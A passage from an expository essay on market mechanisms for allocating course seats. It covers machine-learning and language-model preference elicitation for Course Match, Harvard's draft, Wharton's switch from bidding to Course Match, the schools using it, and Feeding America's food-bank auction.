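Soumalias and colleagues tested MLCM on simulated markets of 100 students, each wanting five of 25 courses, with 625 seats in total. In the main version, each student's favourites come from a set of nine popular courses. Some groups of courses are complements and others are substitutes.

On the form, the simulated students leave out the half of the courses they value least, forget almost half of the remaining pairwise adjustments, and make random errors in what they do report. The researchers tuned these mistakes until the forms resembled those in Budish and Kessler's experiment. Like the real students, the simulated ones gave values to about 12.5 courses and entered about one adjustment each. Their reports contradicted their true preferences in 19% of comparisons, against 16% in the laboratory.

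The table shows the average over 500 markets. A score of 100 is the average utility when Course Match knows everyone's full preferences.

| | Average utility | Utility of the worst-off student |
|---|---|---|
| Random serial dictatorship | 76.5 | 30.3 |
| Course Match | 79.3 | 41.5 |
| MLCM, 1 question | 80.1 | 42.6 |
| MLCM, 5 questions | 85.2 | 49.0 |
| MLCM, 10 questions | 87.6 | 52.2 |
| MLCM, 20 questions | 90.2 | 55.1 |
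| Course Match, no mistakes on the form | 98.8 | 72.7 |

When students answer ten questions, average utility is 10.5% higher than under Course Match, and the worst-off student's utility is 25.8% higher. Ten questions about random pairs of schedules add less than one point to either figure.

Mistakes on the form reduce average utility by almost 20 points, while replacing random serial dictatorship with Course Match raises it by only about three. Accurate reporting therefore matters far more in these markets than the choice between those two mechanisms. The form also can't express interactions among three or more courses, but this lowers average utility by only about one point, a figure that depends on how the researchers generated the preferences.

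The gains are smaller when only six courses are popular, at 6.7% for the average student and 16.5% for the worst-off. The researchers consider demand this concentrated extreme. But the simulated mistakes match the laboratory results more closely here, with contradictions in 17% of comparisons, so the smaller gains may be the better estimate.

**Larger and smaller mistakes.** When the researchers made all mistakes 50% larger, ten questions raised average utility by 24.2% and the worst-off student's by 66.0%. But these simulated students are much less accurate than Wharton's. They value only about six courses, and their forms contradict a third of their choices. With mistakes half the standard size, MLCM still did better in the main version. Across the other versions, the researchers report a clear advantage only when mistakes are at least three quarters of the standard size.

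The main tests assume that students answer every comparison correctly. If they get 16% wrong, the gains from ten questions fall to 6.2% and 13.1%, or to 3.5% and 7.7% with six popular courses.

This assumption affects the calibration too. The researchers counted every contradiction in the laboratory as a mistake on the form. If some were careless choices instead, real forms are more accurate than the simulated ones and real answers are less accurate. Both differences would make the questions less useful.

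There is also no error data for the simpler forms at Columbia and Toronto, where students sort courses into priority groups and rank them within each group. The survey by Bissias and colleagues collected real preferences, but only for individual courses, so it can't be used to test whether a model has learned which courses a student wants together.

Even in the simulations, answering questions leaves some students with worse schedules. A student who answers ten questions when nobody else answers any gets a better schedule 78.5% of the time and a worse one 10.4% of the time. When the schedule is worse, the average loss is about 9%.

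### Letting a language model answer

Twenty questions on top of a long form may be too many for some students. In *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment*, Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had a language model answer questions instead. The student still fills in the form, but also describes their preferences in writing, for example that two courses go well together or that labs should be in the morning. The language model uses this description to answer about 300 comparisons for the student, and the program trains the student's neural network on the answers as before.

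Most of the tests used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024. When asked directly for an answer, it picked the better schedule about 60% of the time. Accuracy rose to 72% when the researchers had it first list the courses in each schedule, then how much the student wanted them, then any complements and substitutes.

That still leaves more than a quarter of the answers wrong, so the training has to limit their influence. Suppose the network gives probability p to the answer the language model chose. The usual penalty is −ln p, which grows without limit as p approaches zero, so a few wrong answers can distort the network badly. The researchers instead used (1 − p^q)/q with q = 0.3, which stays below about 3.3.

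With this penalty, students' schedules were worth 19.3% more than with the form alone, compared with 8.3% more with the usual penalty. About 74% of students did better and 26% did worse. Other combinations of language models gave gains of 21% to 22%.

The researchers also argue that the student's true values minimise the penalty whenever accuracy is above 50%. The theorem they cite requires the penalties for the two possible answers to add up to the same total whatever p is, which is true for q = 1 but not for q = 0.3. In their own tests, accuracy just above 50% wasn't enough. When they replaced the language model with random answers that were right 55% of the time, students were 14% worse off than with the form alone. At 60%, they were only 4% better off.

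At 70% accuracy, the random answers produced a gain of 26.5%, more than the language model's answers did at 72% accuracy. This suggests that the language model's mistakes follow a pattern that misleads the network more than random mistakes do. The researchers note that the model did poorly when a comparison depended on weighing quantities.

The 19.3% gain is not comparable with MLCM's 10.5%, because this test gave every course unlimited seats, so each simulated student received the five courses that the network ranked highest. In the same setting, the gain was 14.2% when the student answered 20 questions correctly.

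A bigger weakness is that a language model wrote the descriptions from the simulated students' true preferences, with instructions to cover every group of complements and substitutes and leave nothing out. So a simulated student who forgot half the courses when filling in the form still remembered all of them in the description. Real students would probably forget many of the same things in both.

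Shorter descriptions produced smaller gains: 10% at about 180 words and 6.5% at about 80 words, the latter too small to distinguish from chance. Better language models can't recover preferences that a student never mentions, but they should make fewer mistakes with what the student does write. In a small pilot, OpenAI's o1 answered more than 80% of comparisons correctly, but the researchers stopped because of the cost. Models have since become better and cheaper.

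Similar work exists for auctions, where participants pay with real money. *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* (2025) proposes language models that question bidders in ordinary language and pass what they learn to the auction.

### When a learned model enters the market

Soumalias and colleagues argue that MLCM, like Course Match, is strategy-proof in the large, since one student's answers have almost no effect on prices in a large market. They adopted the stronger envy condition that had removed most opportunities to gain by lying in tests of the A-CEEI solver. They also rejected a single model for all students because one student's answers could then have changed the program's estimate of another's preferences, giving everyone a reason to answer last.

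But this argument doesn't account for a difference between the two mechanisms. Course Match buys the affordable schedule that the student's own report ranks highest, while MLCM buys the one that the model ranks highest, which may not be the student's favourite even if every answer was truthful. A student could therefore gain by exaggerating in a way that corrects the model's mistakes. This would be hard to do deliberately without seeing the model, so the risk is probably small, but the usual proof doesn't rule it out.

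Soumalias and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee. If a model estimates a student's value for every schedule to within ε, the student gets a schedule worth within 2ε of the best one their budget allows, and the one-course limit on envy also holds to within 2ε. In the 2025 tests with a language model, the trained networks were off by about 31 points on average, so ε must be at least that large. The guarantee therefore allows a loss of about 61 points, more than most single courses were worth to the example student in that paper.

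If a school uses a language model, its instructions to the model can also affect the outcome. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) studies language models that act as students in deferred acceptance, and reports that the way the mechanism is presented affects their behaviour even when the matching algorithm stays the same. Rewording the instructions might therefore change some students' schedules even if no student changed their description.

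Students would also find the result harder to check, because they can add up the numbers on a Course Match form but can't do the same with a neural network. MLCM lets students try the questions and then return to their original form. One version also converts each trained network back into course values and pairwise adjustments before computing the allocation. This version performed as well as the main one in simulations, though the computation took over an hour. The researchers designed it to work with existing Course Match software, but a school could also use it to show students the numbers used in the allocation.

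A language model's written reasons are a poor substitute for such numbers. The 2025 paper prints one answer as an example of a correct choice, but the reasoning in that answer lists courses 12 and 22 as complements and, a few lines later, as substitutes. A student who read it would learn little about why the language model chose as it did.

There appears to be no published trial of either method with real students choosing courses. Columbia Business School's *Course Match Overview* describes a system that works from the rankings students submit, and doesn't mention a learned model. For a first trial of MLCM, Soumalias and colleagues suggest also running Course Match on the same students' original forms, then asking each student which of the two schedules they prefer. This would measure the gain without assuming how students make mistakes, and show how many questions they are willing to answer.

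## Pseudomarkets in use: course allocation and food banks

Business schools allocated course seats long before A-CEEI existed, mostly through drafts and token auctions. Students learned to act strategically in both, and Harvard Business School has unusually good records of how much this hurt them.

### Harvard's draft

Each year the school assigned about 9,000 seats in elective courses to about 900 second-year students. Every student ranked the courses. A computer went through the students in random order, gave each their highest-ranked course that still had a seat, and reversed the order for the next round.

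A student whose favourite course rarely fills up does better not to list it first, because it will still be available in the third round and the early picks can go to popular courses. But when many students do this, the popular courses fill faster, and those who really want them lose out. A student can also misjudge demand, rank a course too low and miss it.

*The Multi-unit Assignment Problem* (Budish and Cantillon, 2010) uses both the rankings students submitted to the draft in 2005–06 and a school survey of which courses they actually wanted that year. About 82% of students submitted rankings consistent with a best response to everyone else's. The paper compares the draft as students played it with two simulations, one in which everyone was truthful and one that used random serial dictatorship.

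| | Draft, truthful reports | Draft, as played | Random serial dictatorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students who get their favourite course | 83% | 60% | 47% |
| Average rank of a student's ten courses (5.5 is perfect) | 7.76 | 8.35 | 8.94 |

Strategic play clearly harmed nearly half the students and clearly helped only 5%. In the resulting allocation, a computer could find mutually beneficial trades involving 84% of students and 15% of seats.

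The draft still did better than random serial dictatorship, which nobody can manipulate. Suppose Ann ranks four single-seat courses A, B, C, D, Ben ranks them B, A, C, D, and each takes two. Under serial dictatorship, if Ann goes first, she takes A and B, and Ben loses his favourite to someone who ranked it second. Budish and Cantillon call this "callousness". In a draft, Ann takes A, Ben takes B and C, and Ann takes D, so both get their favourites. Callousness gets worse as schedules get longer, because a student who chooses early may fill a tenth slot with a course that a later student ranks first.

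These comparisons depend on honest survey answers and on simple assumptions about how rankings of courses translate into preferences over schedules. The published version, Budish and Cantillon (2012), reached the same conclusion and proposed a new draft mechanism that reduces the harm from strategic play.

### Auctions with token money

Many other business schools, including Wharton, gave students points to bid for courses. Sönmez and Ünver (2010) showed in *Course Bidding at Business Schools* that such auctions can fail to produce market outcomes, because bids are used both to measure preferences and to claim seats, and these uses conflict, as described earlier.

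Students who guess prices wrongly can also lose courses they have enough points to get. A student who expects their favourite course to be free might bid 10 points on it and save the rest for other courses. If the price turns out to be 15, the student loses the seat. Budish and colleagues note that a student with ample tokens could even end up with no courses. Unlike unspent money, leftover points have no use outside the auction. A-CEEI avoids these mistakes because the computer chooses each student's schedule after it has set the prices.

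By 2013, the last year of Wharton's auction, only 24% of students gave its registration system one of the top two scores for effectiveness.

### Wharton's switch

Wharton replaced the auction with Course Match in fall 2013, after the laboratory experiment with its students. The fall run covered 1,650 students and 285 courses, and the spring run covered 1,700 students and 344 courses. Students filled fewer than three quarters of the seats in each term, so only particular courses were short of seats. In the fall, 154 courses had a positive price.

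The school had to teach students to describe their preferences instead of bidding. The form used the values each student had entered to show a calendar of their highest-ranked schedules, so that they could correct the values if the order looked wrong. In early tests, some students thought they could get around the limit of 100 points per course by entering huge adjustments for pairs of courses, so the designers capped the adjustments at 200. Wharton's *Course Match User Manual v2.1* (2020) explains the budgets and prices and works through an example. Wharton's Course Match page now also has a video by Gérard Cachon, one of the designers, and tells students to give a value to every section they could imagine taking.

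Popular courses became more evenly spread. This table shows how many of the 20 most expensive courses each second-year student got:

| Courses among the top 20 | Auction, fall 2012 | Course Match, fall 2013 | Auction, spring 2013 | Course Match, spring 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 13% | 54% | 32% |
| One | 43% | 71% | 38% | 65% |
| Two | 20% | 15% | 8% | 4% |
| Three or more | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

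I expect near-equal budgets alone would produce much of this, since a student can't buy three courses that each cost more than a third of their tokens.

Some students who got none of these courses may not have wanted any, so the table is better evidence that Course Match stopped a few students from collecting the popular courses than that students liked their schedules more.

The school's annual survey asked about satisfaction directly. These are the shares of students who answered 6 or 7 on a seven-point scale:

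| | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 (Course Match) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The registration system is effective | 43% | 43% | 34% | 24% | 53% |
| Satisfied with my schedule | – | – | – | 45% | 64% |
| The system allocates classes fairly | – | – | – | 28% | 65% |

These changes are large, but the 29-point rise in the effectiveness score is measured from the auction's worst year. The rise from 2010 was 10 points. Wharton added the other two questions when it was already planning to retire the auction, and they have only one year of answers about it.

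The survey also can't separate the effect of the mechanism from the effects of other changes made at the same time. Students got a new form and a preview of their schedules, and they no longer had to bid in rounds. They might have welcomed these changes even with a different algorithm. Wharton's MBA takes two years, so the first-year students of 2014 had never used the auction. The course list also changed, and no similar school kept its auction that year as a comparison. The laboratory experiment is better evidence about the mechanism because the same students received a schedule from each mechanism, and it found a much smaller advantage.

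The reports to Course Match can also help the school decide where to add a section, a benefit that doesn't depend on the survey. If two courses each have 60 seats and 60 students, they look equally popular in the enrolment figures. The reports might show that 200 students would take one of them if it had room and only 20 would take the other.

### Who uses it in 2026

According to Wharton's *Fall 2026 Course Match Newsletter* (2026), each student gets 5,000 tokens, plus 500 for completing a survey. The random differences that break ties were at most 80 tokens in the original design, so a student who completes the survey has a larger budget than every classmate who doesn't. If Course Match still adds 10% to budgets when it fills empty seats, one student could spend almost 23% more than another. With a gap that large, the one-course limit on envy would still hold for schedules of five courses,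 where it allows a gap of 25%, but not for schedules of eight, where it allows about 14%.

The newsletter also describes a preference that is hard to report on the form. Students may take Real Estate Development only if they have taken an earlier real estate course or take it in the same term. A student who still needs the earlier course can assign values to both but get only Real Estate Development, and Wharton then drops the student from it. A careful student could give Real Estate Development a value of 1 and put the rest of its worth into an adjustment for the pair, but few students are likely to think of that.

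Most other users get the system from Cognomos, a company formed in 2017 to spread it. Its directors include two of Wharton's senior computing staff. Columbia Business School uses the system, and UCLA's Anderson School replaced course bidding with it. The University of Toronto's law faculty used it for upper-year courses in 2025–26, and Vassar, an undergraduate college, used it for preregistration in April 2026.

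These schools have replaced Wharton's numbers with the ranked priority groups mentioned earlier. The University of Toronto's *A Guide to Using Course Match*, written for psychology students, lists four groups. Columbia Business School's *MBA Course Match Course Selection Guide* describes the same groups and adds rules that let a student ask for at most one, two or three courses from a list. Such a rule solves the earlier problem of the student who would take any two of three evening classes but not all three. The Toronto guide describes no way to mark two courses as worth more together, so the simpler form loses some of A-CEEI's appeal for allocating bundles.

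Vassar also no longer gives students equal budgets. Sophomores get about 10% more tokens than first-years, juniors 25% more and seniors 50% more. When students take four courses each, envy is guaranteed not to exceed one course only if budgets are within a third of one another, so a first-year may envy a senior by more than one course. Colleges that let seniors choose first already accept larger inequalities.

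No school is known to have dropped Course Match after a failure, though schools have little reason to publish complaints on their websites. The schools all expect students to want changes. Wharton and Columbia hold a separate add/drop period after the results, and Wharton's does not use tokens. Wharton processes requests from the first two days in random order within each class year, and later requests in the order they arrive.

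Few universities use Course Match. Kornbluth and Kushnir count more than 6,500 undergraduate institutions in the United States, with nearly twenty million students. Princeton, Duke, Notre Dame and many others still let students choose courses roughly in order of seniority.

### An auction for food banks

Feeding America, a charity that passes donated food to more than 200 food banks, uses token money without asking for full preferences or computing an equilibrium. Until 2005 it allocated food through a queue. When a food bank reached the top, the charity offered it a truckload, which it had a few hours to accept or refuse. The charity took little account of what each food bank already had from local donors, so it might offer more potatoes to one with a warehouse full of them.

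Since then, food banks have bid for truckloads in a currency called shares. Sealed-bid auctions take place twice each weekday, and the highest bidder pays its bid. The charity then redistributes the spent shares, giving more to food banks that serve more people in need. A food bank that needs pasta can bid heavily today, while one with full shelves can save its shares for later. Bids can be negative, so a food bank can earn shares by taking food that nobody else wants.

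Canice Prendergast, an economist who helped design the system, estimated in *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (2022) that it raised the value of the food by 21%. Small food banks obtained 72% more pounds per client than large ones, with little loss of nutrition. Donors also gave over 100 million more pounds a year after 2005, although the increase could have other causes as well.

A small food bank can't easily bid for a whole truckload by itself or spare an employee to watch the auction, so equal treatment alone would not have made the auction fair. The charity therefore let food banks bid jointly, borrow shares without interest and have the charity's employees bid for them.

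Food banks have to guess what others will bid, as Wharton's students did. But they bid all year, so they learn the usual prices, and the shares they save keep their value. A food bank that loses a load of cereal on Monday can bid for another on Tuesday, but a student who loses a course may have to rebuild a whole schedule and may not get another chance before graduating. An institution that repeatedly allocates similar things may therefore do well with a simple auction, while one that allocates whole schedules once a term has more reason to compute an equilibrium.

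### Why nobody seems to run the Hylland–Zeckhauser market

There appears to be no documented case of an institution using the Hylland–Zeckhauser market, more than 45 years after its publication. Kornbluth and Kushnir name Wharton and Columbia as users of A-CEEI but mention the Hylland–Zeckhauser market only as theory. Course Match, which uses A-CEEI, isn't a version of that market either, since A-CEEI gives the same result as random serial dictatorship when each person wants one object.

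Computation may have been a serious obstacle in 1979, but it is a poor explanation now. Wharton adopted a mechanism that required solving billions of small optimisation problems per run, even though finding its equilibrium is PPAD-complete in the worst case. A college could therefore have tried a pseudomarket to allocate a few hundred rooms.

Opacity is not a convincing explanation either. Budish called A-CEEI "complicated" in several ways, including its fixed-point problem and its reliance on approximations, yet Wharton's students rated it as fairer than the auction, which they could follow round by round. But these students were already used to token money, and students used to a simple room lottery might be more suspicious.

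The need for numerical reports probably matters more. Wharton collects numbers from 0 to 100, so a school can do it, but the other schools moved to four groups, which suggests that reporting numbers is a burden. Course Match can work with rough values, but sorting rooms into four groups wouldn't reveal the attitudes to gambles that the Hylland–Zeckhauser market needs.

The biggest difference between course allocation and single-object assignment seems to be the quality of the alternatives. For single objects, random serial dictatorship is truthful and quick to explain. For schedules, it did worse in the Harvard data than a draft that students were openly manipulating, and Wharton's auction had lost most of its users' confidence. Schools could see that they had a problem with courses, and A-CEEI was a possible solution. The waste in a room lottery is much harder to see, because no student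 can point to a swap that would help both sides once the draw is over, and students don't complain about not being offered a better lottery.

A-CEEI also had people working to get it adopted. Two of the four researchers who described Course Match in 2017 were Wharton professors when the school adopted it, and a company later took over selling the system and training staff elsewhere. The Hylland–Zeckhauser market seems never to have had such insiders or a company to sell it.
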